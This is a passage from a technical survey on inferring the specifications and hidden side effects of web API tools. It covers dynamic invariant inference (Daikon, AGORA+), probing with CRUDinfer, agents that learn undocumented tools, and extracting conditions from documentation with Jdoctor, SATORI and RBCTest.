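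The two studies' precision figures, 96% and roughly two thirds, are hard to compare because the second study used a stricter standard, since a clause can be provable but irrelevant. Nimmer and Ernst also left out redundant invariants and those that ESC/Java's language couldn't express. The first study measured recall only against what the verifier needed, and the second only against what programmers had chosen to write, which Polikarpova and colleagues found to be generally incomplete and occasionally wrong.

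Daikon missed some clauses because its templates couldn't express them. One of Nimmer and Ernst's programs stores a queue in an array that wraps around. The clause "unused slots are empty" depends on a condition with several nested cases, which no template covered, and recall for that program was 76%. In *Inferring Better Contracts*, Wei, Furia and colleagues (2011) complained that inference tools tend to produce the simple assertions that programmers already find easy to write. Their own tool used such assertions as a starting point for more sophisticated ones.

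*Fuzzing Class Specifications* (2022) also goes beyond fixed templates, by generating candidates at random from a grammar, which a developer can edit to change the kinds of clause it produces. Its tool, SpecFuzzer, still relies on traces to eliminate false candidates, and more of these survive when there are more candidates. SpecFuzzer therefore groups similar survivors and uses mutants to decide which ones a developer should look at first. Neither step adds evidence about the real program. If no trace deletes a player with enrolments, a richer grammar will only produce more ways of stating that enrolments don't change.

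### AGORA and AGORA+

Outsiders can't instrument the code behind most web APIs, so *AGORA* (Alonso, Segura and Ruiz-Cortés, 2023) infers likely invariants from requests and responses alone. It treats the request parameters as a procedure's arguments and the response fields as its return value. To generate test oracles, it outputs a list of properties that a correct response should have.

A converter called Beet prepares the data for Daikon. According to the tool's documentation, isa-group's *Beet*, it takes an OpenAPI specification and a table in which each row holds the arguments and response of one call. Beet uses the specification to write a declaration file, which lists the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the table to write a trace file with the values from each call. For deletePlayer, the declarations would include the argument `pid` and response fields such as `return.pid`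 and `return.name`.

The documentation works through an operation of the music service Spotify that lists an album's tracks. One property a correct response should have is that the number of tracks returned is no larger than the `limit` in the request. A schema can't express this, because it describes the request and the response separately. Here are some of the invariants that the method reports for the artists in the response:

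```
return.href is Url
LENGTH(return.href)==57
return.type == "artist"
LENGTH(return.type)==6
return.id is a substring of return.href
```

The first and last invariants are plausible long-term properties. The fixed length of 57 characters could stop holding if Spotify reorganised its web addresses. The fourth line follows from the third, because "artist" has six letters, so the filter for redundant invariants evidently misses some.

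Some templates, such as checks for web addresses and fixed lengths, suit web data better than Daikon's original ones. The developers modified Daikon after studying 40 APIs with more than 700 operations, and they report that this raised its precision on web APIs by more than 30%. An extended version, AGORA+, followed in 2025. Ernst, Daikon's original developer, is one of its four authors.

| | AGORA | AGORA+ |
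|---|---|---|
| Types of invariant | 105 | 106 |
| Test set | 11 operations from 7 APIs | 25 operations from 20 APIs |
| Precision | 81.2% | 80% |
| Share of planted errors caught | about 60% | 48% |
| Real bugs found | 11 | 32 |

Precision hardly changed on a much broader test set, which is good evidence that the first result was not due to a lucky choice of APIs. About one in five reported invariants is still wrong, so a developer has to confirm each one before using it as a test. Arithmetic comparisons, such as "pid < players", cause most of the false positives, and the tool has an option to discard all of them.

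The drop in planted errors caught, from 60% to 48%, may only reflect harder operations, but it means that about half of the errors violated none of the reported invariants. In *SATORI*, Alonso, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2025) identify the need for varied, fault-free traces as AGORA+'s main limitation. Their own method reads only the specification, and it scored slightly higher on the types of clause that both methods support.

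Invariants inferred from faulty traces can still be useful. For a hotel API, AGORA+ reported that the number of beds in a room was at least 0. This was accurate, because the API returned some rooms with no beds, but a person reading it would wonder why 0 was possible. The invariant therefore helped people find the bug, whereas an automated test built from it would have kept accepting rooms with no beds.

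Daikon can also eliminate a true clause because of one odd value, since it drops a candidate at its first counterexample. For example, the film database OMDb returns "N/A" for missing values, and a single "N/A" in a field of web addresses would refute "this field is a URL". Beet's users can list such placeholders for it to ignore.

### Why a correct response can hide a wrong effect

AGORA's invariants describe how a response relates to its request, which covers most of what a caller needs for a search or lookup. When a call changes something, the invariants may hold even if the change goes wrong.

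Suppose the tournament API has an operation that renames a player. The request contains the new name, and the response contains the player's record. A faulty server copies the name from the request into the response but never saves it:

| Name in the request | Name in the response | Name in the database afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ana | Anna |
| Joao | Joao | John |
| Mei | Mei | May |

Daikon would report that the name in the response equals the name in the request. This is true of every call, so more traces would not refute it. It is also true of a correct server, so it can't show that this server is faulty. Only a GET request after the call would reveal that the old name is still there.

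The four mutants of deletePlayer from the first section show the same weakness. Each of them, even the one that does nothing, could return `200 OK` and the record of the player in the request, as the real tool does. Invariants over the request and response would then reject none of them.

AGORA and AGORA+ did well at catching errors that Alonso and colleagues planted in the APIs' outputs. These results don't show how well the tools would catch faults that alter the stored state without changing the response.

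Daikon cannot infer the effect from a later GET request in the same log using Beet's table as it stands. Each row holds one call, and Daikon analyses each operation separately, so no candidate invariant can relate the arguments of deletePlayer to the enrolments that a later GET request returns. Someone first has to combine the calls into one record.

### What a log must add

Inside an instrumented program, Daikon can record the state at a procedure's entry and exit. For a remote tool, the logger has to obtain the state through observer calls just before and just after the call, and store everything together. A record for the deletion of player 51 might contain:

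```
operation:  deletePlayer
argument:   pid = 51
before:     player 51 exists          yes
            enrolments of player 51   3
            all enrolments            352
            all tournaments           12
response:   200, record of player 51
after:      player 51 exists          no
            enrolments of player 51   0
            all enrolments            349
            all tournaments           12
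```

The values under "before" supply orig(x), and Daikon can then infer invariants using its existing templates. But it can only report on variables in the record. If nobody queries the enrolments, Daikon can't detect that they disappear, however many traces it is given.

Querying everything before and after every call would be slow, and storage can become a problem even within one program. Nimmer and Ernst had to leave three classes out of their largest example because recording every use took too much space. Storing a short fingerprint of each list, computed from its contents, uses fewer resources. If the fingerprint changes, the call affected the list, and the logger can then fetch the details. Counts use even fewer resources but can mislead, since a faulty call that deletes one enrolment and creates another leaves the total the same.

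The log should also include failed calls. In a log of only successful calls, "the player exists" and "pid < players" both hold before every call, so the log doesn't show which one the tool requires. A successful deletion of player 900 in a system with 130 players would refute the second condition, and a 404 for a missing player would support the first. Beet already separates response codes, which makes it possible to compare successes with failures.

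Timing can corrupt the record in two ways. First, if another user enrols someone between the two snapshots, the enrolment total no longer falls by the expected number, and Daikon permanently discards a true clause because of one call. The logger can avoid this by working on a private copy of the system, or by marking records that overlap with other writes so that the analysis can skip them. Second, if a background job removes the enrolments a minute after the deletion, a snapshot taken immediately will support the false clause that they survive, so slow effects require a later snapshot too. Test environments for agents can make this easier because they can record how the whole state changed after every call, with no other users interfering.

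Some effects of a call, such as a farewell email, don't appear in the response to any GET request. To record the email, the logger has to find it in the mail server's log and match it to the call that caused it.

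## Calling a tool to find out what it changes

If no log contains the deletion of an enrolled player, a program can create a player, enrol them, delete them and look at what changed. It can also repeat a call or vary one thing at a time, which is impossible with a fixed log.

The basic probe uses other calls to read the system's state before and after the call under test, so the prober must first know which calls only read. The HTTP method is only a hint. *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (Sahin and Arcuri, 2026) mentions APIs in which a GET request created a record.

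A prober can also start without such hints. Karlsson, Hughes and colleagues (*Exploring API Behaviours Through Generated Examples*, 2023) replaced the names of operations with neutral ones such as "operation-1" and had a program call them in generated sequences. If the same call returns different results at two points in a sequence, the program infers that something between them changed the state. An operation that never causes such a difference is probably a query. The inference can fail when a call's result depends on the time or on chance, so it helps to repeat the call with nothing in between.

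### CRUDinfer step by step

Pasqua and colleagues' tool, CRUDinfer, has a narrower aim. It labels each operation of a web API as creating, reading, updating or deleting a certain type of record, and distinguishes reading one record from reading a list. It needs only the OpenAPI specification and a running copy of the API.

1. Give every operation a starting label, taken from its HTTP method or from another program. All labels start as unconfirmed.
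2. Pick an unconfirmed operation. Operations that need no input come first, and reads come before writes, because the later tests rely on them.
3. Run the test pattern for the operation's label, which is a fixed sequence of calls such as creating a record and then reading it.
4. Compare the responses with the pattern's conditions, and confirm the label if they hold.
5. If they don't hold, retry with other inputs. If the test still fails, guess a new label from what the failed calls did and test that one. If this fails too, try all the patterns and accept the first that passes. If none does, put the operation aside for later.
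6. Repeat until every operation has a confirmed label or the budget runs out.

| Label | Calls | Conditions for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Read | list, read, read, list | the two reads agree, and the number of records stays the same |
| Create | list, create, read, list | the record read matches the one sent, and the list has grown by one |
| Update | list, create, update, read, list | the record has the new values, and the update adds or removes no record |
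| Delete | list, create, delete, delete again, list | the first deletion succeeds, the second fails, and the right record has gone |

Some of these calls are optional. For example, if an API has no operation that lists players, the delete pattern is shortened to create, delete, delete again. Every call in a pattern except the operation under test must already have a confirmed label.

CRUDinfer tries random inputs first, then values from earlier responses. All the calls in a test must concern the same record, so CRUDinfer looks for a parameter whose name ends in "id" or "name", which would include `pid`, and treats it as the record's identifier.

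### A GET request that deletes a player

Suppose the tournament API has an old operation, `GET /players/{pid}/remove`. The example is invented, because the benchmark that Pasqua and colleagues used contains no deletion by GET (its one deletion with the wrong method is a POST). CRUDinfer takes the starting label "read" from the method and runs the read pattern:

```
GET /players              120 players
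GET /players/42/remove    200, record of player 42
GET /players/42/remove    404
GET /players              119 players
```

The second removal fails and the list has shrunk, so the results don't match the pattern. CRUDinfer retries with other identifiers in case the input was at fault, and each retry deletes another player. The study's settings allow up to seven attempts at a failing sequence. The shrinking list then suggests the label "delete". The results match the delete pattern because the first removal works, the second fails, and the right player is gone from the list.

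This discovery depends on the 404. If the API returned 200 whether or not the player existed, the operation could never pass the delete pattern. Once no players were left, it would pass the read pattern instead, because it would return the same empty result twice and leave the list empty. This happened in the benchmark with a cinema booking API that reported success even for deletions that failed. CRUDinfer labelled many of its delete operations as reads, which is about the worst labelling mistake for an agent because it marks a destructive call as harmless.

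The delete pattern is also stricter than the HTTP standard, because a server may answer the deletion of a missing record with a success code, as Sahin and Arcuri point out. Their own test, added to the API tester EvoMaster, avoids the problem by reading the record before and after a single deletion. On 36 APIs, it found about 13 delete operations in an average run that reported success but left the record readable. More than half were in WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training application, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary APIs.

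Both methods need calls that succeed, which can be hard to produce. In an hour of automatic testing, EvoMaster got a successful response from 65% of the operations in an average API, and from under 4% in the worst case.

### How many labels are right

Pasqua and colleagues tested CRUDinfer on 13 APIs with 395 operations. Two people labelled the operations independently from the source code, and a third settled their disagreements. By these labels, 90 operations (22.8%) had the wrong HTTP method. Of those, 78 were reads, which a client relying on the method will usually treat too cautiously.

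Starting with only the HTTP methods as labels, CRUDinfer had a precision of 95% and a recall of 65%. Pasqua and colleagues don't state what share of operations it left unconfirmed, but their figures imply about 34%, with about 63% labelled correctly and 3% incorrectly.

They also started CRUDinfer from labels produced by two simpler methods. One used an older language-processing technique to compare the words in the specification with the verbs "create", "read", "update" and "delete". The other had a language model read the specification.

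| Method | Precision | Recall | Correct labels as a share of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity alone | 69% | 84% | 61% |
| Language model alone | 83% | 99% | 82% |
| CRUDinfer, starting from HTTP methods | 95% | 65% | 63% |
| CRUDinfer, starting from word similarity | 96% | 66% | 64% |
| CRUDinfer, starting from the language model | 96% | 66% | 64% |

The reported gains in precision, 38.8% over word similarity and 15.1% over the language model, are relative. In percentage points they come to about 27 and 13. (The last two rows of the table are calculated from the relative changes.)

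The three CRUDinfer rows are nearly identical, so the starting labels made little difference. The language model on its own labelled far more operations correctly than CRUDinfer did, but about one in six of its labels was wrong. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong label does. A sensible compromise would be to use the confirmed label where there is one, and otherwise use the model's label, marked as a guess. The model was GPT4All, which is much weaker than current models, so reading the specification would probably work better today.

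CRUDinfer did worst on crAPI, where its recall was 21%. It made errors there partly because crAPI requires logins, and logging in is not a create, read, update or delete operation. CRUDinfer has no label for such operations and sometimes mislabels them.

### Finding the cascade

Even a correct "delete" label is much weaker than a contract for deletePlayer. The delete pattern reads only players, so it can't show what happens to enrolments. Adding a call to `GET /enrolments` isn't enough either, because the pattern often deletes a player it has just created, who has no enrolments. The probe has to change in both respects:

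| | Doesn't read enrolments | Reads enrolments before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a new player | finds that the player is gone | finds that the player is gone and wrongly suggests that enrolments never change |
| Enrols the player first | finds that the player is gone | finds that the player and the enrolment are gone |

Only the probe in the bottom right finds the cascade. The one above it is arguably worse than not looking, since it seems to confirm a false frame condition. A full probe could run like this:

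```
POST   /players        creates player 200
POST   /tournaments    creates tournament 13
POST   /enrolments     enrols player 200 in tournament 13
POST   /enrolments     enrols player 51 in tournament 13
GET    /enrolments     lists both enrolments
DELETE /players/200    returns 200
GET    /enrolments     lists only player 51's enrolment
```

Player 51 serves as a control. Without a second enrolment, the result would also fit a tool that deletes every enrolment in the tournament. The prober would need another case to learn whether the tool deletes enrolments in finished tournaments.

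The position of the first `GET /enrolments` also matters. *Exploring Behaviours of RESTful APIs in an Industrial Setting* (2023) describes a search for call sequences that start and end with the same GET request, with calls in between that change its response. This search could find the cascade because the GET request can be for a different type of record from the one the other calls name. But if the first GET request comes before player 200 enrols, the enrolment is created and removed between the two requests, so it causes no difference between their responses.

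A prober can infer from the `pid` in the enrolment schema that it should enrol the player. One workable rule is to create a record of every type that refers to players before deleting a player, and to read the records of all those types before and after the deletion.

Ribeiro and colleagues reach such states more systematically with a model checker, a program that works through every state a formal model allows. Seven call sequences cover every transition in a model with one player, one tournament and one enrolment. Two of each require 721 sequences, and three of each require about 312,000. The smallest model was enough to expose all three faults in their tournament system, including one in deleteEnrolment that appears only after a player has enrolled. The cascade also needs only one record of each type.

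However, someone has to write the model by hand, and a test that reaches the right state may still not check the right records. The generated contract for deletePlayer reads only the player, so an enrolment could disappear during the test without violating the contract.

### Separating effects from noise

Two readings of the state may differ for reasons unrelated to the call. For example, a record may contain the current time, or another user may have edited it. Sahin and Arcuri deal with this when they test whether PUT requests are idempotent. They send a request, read the state, then send the same request and read the state again. They compare only numbers, booleans and list lengths, and ignore text, where timestamps usually appear.

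In one API, this test found a PUT operation that added another assignment to a list each time it was called. The fault is serious because software between the client and server may resend a PUT request without notice. The same comparison would detect that three enrolments had disappeared, but it would miss a change to a player's name.

They use a different filter for requests that the server rejects. If a field changes after a rejected update, they count the change as an effect only if the new value matches the one in the request, because a clock or an unrelated edit is unlikely to produce that value.

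### Agents that learn tools by using them

A language-model agent can choose its own test calls and describe what it learns in words. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works when the documentation is poor. In one part of the benchmark, functions have names like `function_1` and little or no documentation. In the other two parts, agents must choose among undocumented chess engines or search tools.

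The ToolObserver method alternates between two steps. The agent attempts a task, and then an editor model reads the record of calls and results and rewrites the tool descriptions. For functions that the agent encounters only at test time, the editor has no access to the correct answer, and the cycle ends when it has nothing left to change, usually after two to four rounds.

The agents used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025. When they had a description of each function but no information about its parameters, they scored zero at first because they kept calling the functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised the score to 86%, compared with 95% for full documentation. When GPT-5 had only the meaningless names, it scored 80% with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tries out each tool separately before the task begins.

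These are large improvements, but a better score doesn't prove that the descriptions are true. One of the chess engines plays well in the opening and makes random moves afterwards, but ToolObserver's description wrongly recommended it for simplified positions, "especially endgames". Even so, GPT-5 chose the best engine 40.1% of the time with this set of descriptions, compared with 23.5% without them and 64.4% with accurate ones. On the functions with meaningless names, ToolObserver with GPT-5 scored much higher than Play2Prompt, but its descriptions were less similar to the real documentation.

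The benchmark measures task performance, not knowledge of side effects. Its typical functions fetch the weather or compute the area of a polygon. In the same way, an agent could learn that deletePlayer takes a number and returns a player, and complete every assigned deletion without ever looking at the enrolments.

### Damage, hidden effects and timeouts

On a live system, calling deletePlayer to find out what it changes deletes a real player. Restoring the player requires knowing everything the call removed, which is what the call was supposed to reveal. Some effects can't be undone even with that knowledge. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, a supplier acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it, and the withdrawal doesn't undo what the supplier did.

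Probing therefore belongs in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system that the prober can reset. Pasqua and colleagues, for instance, returned each API to the same initial state before every run. The results apply to the production system only as far as the sandbox behaves like it. If a rule in the production database removes the enrolments, but the sandbox runs on a simpler database without that rule, the probe will show that enrolments survive, which is true only in the sandbox. Permissions can differ as well, so a test account with administrator rights may never get the refusals that an ordinary user would.

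Probing can't reveal effects that no observer call exposes, such as the farewell email, a cancellation fee or an entry in an internal log. Someone who controls the sandbox can add observers, such as a test inbox that catches outgoing mail, but the inbox will catch nothing if the sandbox has email switched off. For a remote tool without such observers, identical readings before and after the call support only the clause "no visible change".

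After a timeout, the caller can't be sure whether the call took effect. If deletePlayer(42) times out and player 42 is gone afterwards, the deletion probably went through. If player 42 is still there, the server may have lost the request or may still be working on it. Repeating the deletion is harmless, but repeating postPlayer could make CRUDinfer's create pattern fail, because the list might have grown by two instead of one.

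Trofimov and Novikov argue that when a caller can't tell whether a call took effect, no strategy on the caller's side works in general. Retrying may duplicate the effect, and assuming success may leave it missing. Trying to reverse the call may refund a payment that never went through. Waiting avoids these errors but doesn't show whether the call took effect. The tool itself must support recovery, for example by reporting the status of an earlier request or by returning the original result when the caller retries. Without such support, a prober should record the outcome as unknown, reset the sandbox and start the test again.

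## Extracting conditions from written documentation

One sentence of documentation can state a rule that would take thousands of test calls to find, and reading it avoids the risk that a test call will delete data, such as a player record. Turning the sentence into a condition that a program can check is difficult. Early systems did this with hand-written rules about grammar and wording, mainly for Java and C# libraries. Newer systems use language models, mainly for web APIs.

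### Rule-based systems

*Inferring Resource Specifications from Natural Language API Documentation* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) describes Doc2Spec, which extracts one action and one resource from each method's description. A statistical model, trained on descriptions labelled by people, scores each word as an action, a resource or neither, and Doc2Spec keeps the highest-scoring action and resource. From "Initiates close of the connection handle at the application level", it extracts (close, connection). Doc2Spec then sorts the methods for each resource into types, such as creating, manipulating and closing, and fits them into a template for the order of calls. The resulting rule for this example is that a program must eventually close a connection it has used. Zhong and colleagues used this rule to find a program that left its connection open when an error occurred.

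An action and a resource together come close to describing an effect, but Doc2Spec uses them only to put calls in order. It also keeps only one resource per description, so from "Deletes a player and the player's enrolments" it would presumably extract (delete, player) and lose the cascading deletion of the enrolments, even though the documentation mentions it.

*Inferring Method Specifications from Natural Language API Descriptions* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that extracts preconditions and postconditions from API documentation. The system finds the sentences that contain one, matches the grammar of each to a template and produces a logical formula. A standard parser can misread programmers' English. In "returns false if path is null", for example, it takes "false" and "null" for adjectives, so the system forces it to treat them as nouns.

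On 2,717 sentences about C# libraries, the system identified contract sentences with 92% precision and 93% recall. It translated 83% of the 1,691 real contract sentences into correct formulas, but code generated from a correct formula can still be wrong. In one published example, the documentation allows a property name to contain lowercase letters, digits and underscores. Read as an ordinary regular expression, the generated condition, `([a-z][0-9][_])*`, accepts only repeated groups of one letter, one digit and one underscore, so it would reject the name `colour`.

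Programmers had already written contracts by hand for one of the libraries. Pandita and colleagues compared 146 of these with 440 inferred ones and found only 21 in common. About 80% of the handwritten contracts simply checked that a value was present and not empty, and many had no counterpart in the text. Documentation writers evidently leave out conditions they consider obvious, and a system that reads only the documentation will miss them.

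Three later systems read Javadoc comments, in which tags mark the text about a method's parameters (`@param`), its return value (`@return`) and the exceptions, or errors, it can throw (`@throws`). The first, @tComment, recognises a few fixed phrasings about null values, such as "must not be null". Toradocu parses whole sentences but handles only exceptions (Goffi, Gorla and colleagues, 2016, *Automatic Generation of Oracles for Exceptional Behaviors*). Its successor, Jdoctor, handles all three tags (Blasi, Goffi and colleagues, 2018, *Translating Code Comments to Procedure Specifications*).

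### One sentence through Jdoctor

JGraphT is a Java library for graphs, which are networks of points (vertices) joined by edges. Its method `edgesOf` takes a vertex and returns the edges that touch it. According to the comment, the method throws a `NullPointerException` "if vertex is not found in the graph". Jdoctor translates this as follows:

1. Tidy the text into a grammatical sentence. Comments often lack a subject or a verb, so "num, a positive number" would become "num is a positive number".
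2. Parse the sentence into a subject, "vertex", and a predicate, "is not found in the graph".
3. Match the subject to something in the code by spelling. Here it matches the parameter `vertex`.
4. Match the predicate. Jdoctor first tries a list of stock phrases, such as "is positive" for `> 0`, but none fits. It then looks for a method with a similarly spelled name, allowing at most two changed letters, and finds none. Finally it compares meanings, using a model that places related words close together, and picks the method `containsVertex`.
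5. Put the pieces together: if `containsVertex(vertex)` is false, `edgesOf` throws a `NullPointerException`.

The OpenAPI entry for deletePlayer describes its 404 response with a very similar phrase, "Player not found". A version of Jdoctor for web APIs would have no code to search, so it would have to match the phrase to an observer call, `GET /players/{pid}`.

Even a correct translation can leave the contract ambiguous. Blasi and colleagues found comments that describe a null argument as invalid but also specify the exception thrown if the argument is null. Perhaps callers must never pass null, or they may pass it and rely on the exception. The 404 response is ambiguous in the same way. "The player exists" could be a precondition of `deletePlayer`, as in the contract from the first section, or the operation could accept any `pid` and guarantee a 404 for a missing player. In the second case,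 an agent could safely call `deletePlayer` to make sure that a player is gone.

### Accuracy, and wordings that defeat the rules

Blasi and colleagues translated 829 Javadoc comments from six Java libraries by hand and compared Jdoctor's output with their own:

| What the comment describes | Comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions (`@param`) | 243 | 96% | 97% |
| Return values (`@return`) | 118 | 71% | 69% |
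| Exceptions (`@throws`) | 468 | 97% | 79% |
| All | 829 | 92% | 83% |

On the same comments, @tComment had a precision of 90% and a recall of 24%, and Toradocu 61% and 23%. (Blasi and colleagues had to rebuild @tComment from its published description.)

Jdoctor did worst on return values, the only category about calls that succeed. Even this category covers little about effects, because programmers normally describe a method's effects in the opening text of the comment, before the tags, and Jdoctor doesn't read that text. For example, it would derive no postcondition from the opening "Deletes the player and all enrolments".

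Some wordings defeat Jdoctor because it expects each subject and each predicate to correspond to a single piece of code:

| Wording | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| "the sorted array" | checking the order takes a loop |
| "if xval and yval have different sizes" | the condition compares two things |
| "n+1 if no overflows occur" | the code has to detect an overflow |

The overall scores also depend on well-written comments. The six libraries were well maintained, and the sample left out classes with fewer than five comments. A later test on 15 other Java projects, with 389 known conditions, gave much lower figures. In that test, *Tratto* (Molinelli, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) compared Jdoctor with GPT-4o and with the paper's own system, TRATTO. TRATTO builds a condition piece by piece. At each step, grammar rules list the pieces that would still give valid Java, and a language model with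 7 billion parameters picks one.

| System | Precision | Recall | Reworded comments handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jdoctor | 62% | 16% | 49 of 220 |
| TRATTO | 72% | 52% | 195 of 220 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 89% | 208 of 220 |

Jdoctor's recall fell from 83% to 16%. Two of its developers also worked on TRATTO, so a badly configured copy is unlikely to explain the fall. Part of it may come from the choice of conditions, since TRATTO also reads the opening text and the code, which Jdoctor ignores. Two of the 15 projects supplied 46 of Jdoctor's 58 correct conditions, and seven supplied none.

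The last column shows how much the results depend on phrasing. Molinelli and colleagues took 55 comments that all three systems had translated correctly and had ChatGPT reword each in four ways. Jdoctor still succeeded on 53% of the comments with a changed word order, 29% of those with synonyms and 7% of those with typing errors. It failed on every comment that ChatGPT had made less explicit, but failure was sometimes the right result. One such rewording changed "must not be null" to "should be valid", which no longer states the condition, so a system could only guess it.

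GPT-4o's precision is low because it answers nearly every time. It produced 701 wrong or unnecessary conditions, including one that required a value to be either null or not null. Many of its conditions weren't valid Java. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Test Oracle Generation* (Molinelli, 2025) reports a later experiment in which half of the assertions that language models wrote for specific test cases failed to compile or run. A system can avoid this by limiting the form of the model's answers, as TRATTO's grammar does.

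### SATORI: typed questions about each response field

SATORI, which Alonso and colleagues built for web APIs, limits the language model's answers in a simpler way. The model fills in a form about one field of an API response, and an ordinary program turns the form into checks, so the model never writes code.

The business directory Yelp, for example, has a search operation that returns a list of businesses. Each business has a `price` field, which the OpenAPI specification describes as text with the value "one of $, $$, $$$ and $$$$". But the schema accepts any text, so a response with the price "cheap" would be valid.

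SATORI sends the model one prompt for this field. It contains the names of the API and the operation, and the field's name, type, description and example value. A list of questions follows, which depends on the type. For text there are seven: whether the field is a web address, a number, an email address, a date or a time, whether it has a fixed length, and whether it has a fixed set of values. Each question specifies the form of the answer and what to enter if there is no such condition. For `price`, the relevant part of the answer would be:

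```json
"string_specific_values": ["$", "$$", "$$$", "$$$$"]
```

A converter then writes the assertion for Postman, a widely used program for testing APIs:

```javascript
pm.expect(["$", "$$", "$$$", "$$$$"].includes(price)).to.be.true
```

The assertion can then check any number of responses without another call to the model. SATORI supports 17 types of condition, each concerning a single field, so it can't express that a search returns no more businesses than the request's `limit`. AGORA+ can infer that condition from recorded requests and responses.

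### Documents compared with executions

Alonso and colleagues tested SATORI on 17 operations from 12 commercial APIs. They labelled 1,816 response fields by hand, producing 10,645 labels. Most labels record that a field has no condition of a given type, and the published counts imply roughly 1,200 to 1,300 real conditions. AGORA+ received 50 requests and responses for each operation, and its scores are averages over ten such samples. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

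| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATORI with GPT-4o | 81.2% | 68.4% | 74.3% |
| AGORA+, same types of condition | 76.8% | 63.2% | 69.3% |

GPT-4o did best of the 21 models that Alonso and colleagues tried. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters stayed below an F1 of 55%. Those with 12 to 15 billion reached about 70%, and models twice that size did little better. Versions with extra training in reasoning took six to seven times as long, but their F1 was no better. All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so a current model would probably score higher.

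The overall scores are close, but the two methods find different things:

| Condition | SATORI's recall | AGORA+'s recall |
|---|---|---|
| A number has a minimum | 92% | 44% |
| A text has one of a fixed set of values | 85% | 43% |
| A text is a date | 100% | 73% |
| A number has a maximum | 44% | 44% |
| A text has a fixed length | 29% | 84% |
| A number has one of a fixed set of values | 20% | 66% |
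| A list has one of a few fixed sizes | 0% | 77% |

Documentation is better for bounds and lists of allowed values because traces rarely include all of them. The lowest possible latitude is −90, but AGORA+ can only confirm this from a response about the South Pole. A rare value in a documented list may be missing from 50 responses. Executions are better for regularities that nobody wrote down, such as a list that always has the same number of items. A stronger model is unlikely to find these by reading the specification more carefully.

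Some of SATORI's success comes from general knowledge and not from the documentation. In the published extract of Yelp's specification, `latitude` has no description and no bounds, only the type "number". A model can still supply the minimum, −90, from general knowledge about latitude. This works well for facts that are the same in every API, but it is risky where designs differ. *OOPS* (2026), which uses a language model to write OpenAPI specifications from source code, reports that the code of some operations that create a record returned the status code 200 by default, but the model wrote 201, which is considered better practice. APIs also differ in what happens to a deleted player's enrolments, so a guess based on common practice could easily be wrong.

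Of the 1,167 conditions that at least one method found, SATORI alone found 32%, AGORA+ alone found 28%, and both found 40%. Together they found 90% of the labelled conditions, which strongly supports using both when an API is safe to call. But the combined list also includes both methods' mistakes. If none of the wrong conditions overlap, its precision would be about 73%, lower than that of either method alone.

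### Seeded errors and real bugs

Alonso and colleagues measured how much wrong behaviour the conditions rule out by changing one value at a time in recorded responses, 1.7 million times. They had first removed the false conditions by hand, so the results depend on careful review.

| Conditions used | Seeded errors caught |
|---|---|
| SATORI | 31.1% |
| AGORA+, same types of condition | 38.5% |
| AGORA+, all types | 51% |
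| SATORI and AGORA+, all types | 55% |
| Every labelled single-field condition | 47.6% |

The last row shows the upper limit on how many errors SATORI could detect. Even with every true condition of its 17 types, it would miss more than half of them. For example, if a faulty API returns the wrong business name, the name is still text with no particular format, so it violates none of these conditions.

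AGORA+ did better mainly because it also compares fields with each other and with the request. This made the largest difference for the operations that create a GitHub repository and a Spotify playlist, where AGORA+ caught 92.8% of the errors and SATORI 39.5% and 28.9%. The responses of these operations repeat much of the request, so a changed value no longer matches it.

With real bugs, the order was reversed. SATORI found 18 and AGORA+ found 13, only seven of them in every run, for a total of 22 different bugs. Seeded errors are random changes, whereas many of the real bugs were values that the documentation didn't allow, which favours a method that reads the documentation. For instance, Vimeo's API returned an account type missing from the documented list of 14, and Vimeo confirmed the discrepancy. Such a mismatch can also mean that the documentation is wrong. Some Vimeo videos had a field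 of view above the documented maximum, and Vimeo planned to correct the documentation.

SATORI's 1,816 prompts cost $5.11 in total, or $0.28 per bug. An open model with 32 billion parameters found 17 of the 18 bugs.

### Other ways to mine OpenAPI text

OpenAPI descriptions also contain preconditions on arguments, such as the requirement that a search's start date come before its end date. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve REST API Testing* (2023) presented RESTGPT, which uses GPT-3.5 to extract constraints, formats and example values from each parameter's description. RESTGPT adds these to the specification in machine-readable form, so that a test generator can use them to produce valid requests.

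*RBCTest* (Huynh, Le and colleagues, 2025) also extracts conditions on responses, including conditions that link a response to its request. For example, the payment service Stripe lets a caller ask for charges created after a certain time. Every charge in the response should then have a creation time later than that time, a condition that SATORI can't express.

RBCTest first prompts GPT-4o to state what a description implies about a field. It then gives the model that answer and asks whether there is a constraint precise enough to test. The model writes a test for each constraint, and RBCTest drops any test that rejects an example value from the specification.

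Without the two-step prompting and the check against examples, the precision of the tests fell from 89.5% to 75.2% and their recall from 74.3% to 54.5%. The check removed only seven wrong constraints, so nearly all of the benefit came from the two-step prompting. The specifications contained few examples, which limited the check.

Huynh and colleagues report these scores for the constraints themselves:

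| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 11 operations from AGORA+'s test set | 85.1% | 83.7% |
| 8 services, mostly parts of GitLab | 93.6% | 70.6% |

The first row averages over operations, giving each equal weight, while the second pools all the constraints. Pooling the first set as well gives a precision of about 92% and a recall of about 89%, so the two sets differ mainly in recall. These recall figures aren't comparable with SATORI's, because Huynh and colleagues built their reference list from the specifications, whereas SATORI's list also includes regularities that the specifications don't mention.

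Which method found more constraints depended on the quality of the documentation. On the first test set, RBCTest found 328 correct constraints that AGORA+ missed, and AGORA+ found 156 that RBCTest missed. On the second, where many of GitLab's response fields have little or no description, RBCTest found 290 that AGORA+ missed, and AGORA+ found 1,035 that RBCTest missed. With a good description, RBCTest could be much more specific than AGORA+. In an API for Canadian holidays, AGORA+ inferred that a province's identifier has two characters, while RBCTest listed the permitted abbreviations.

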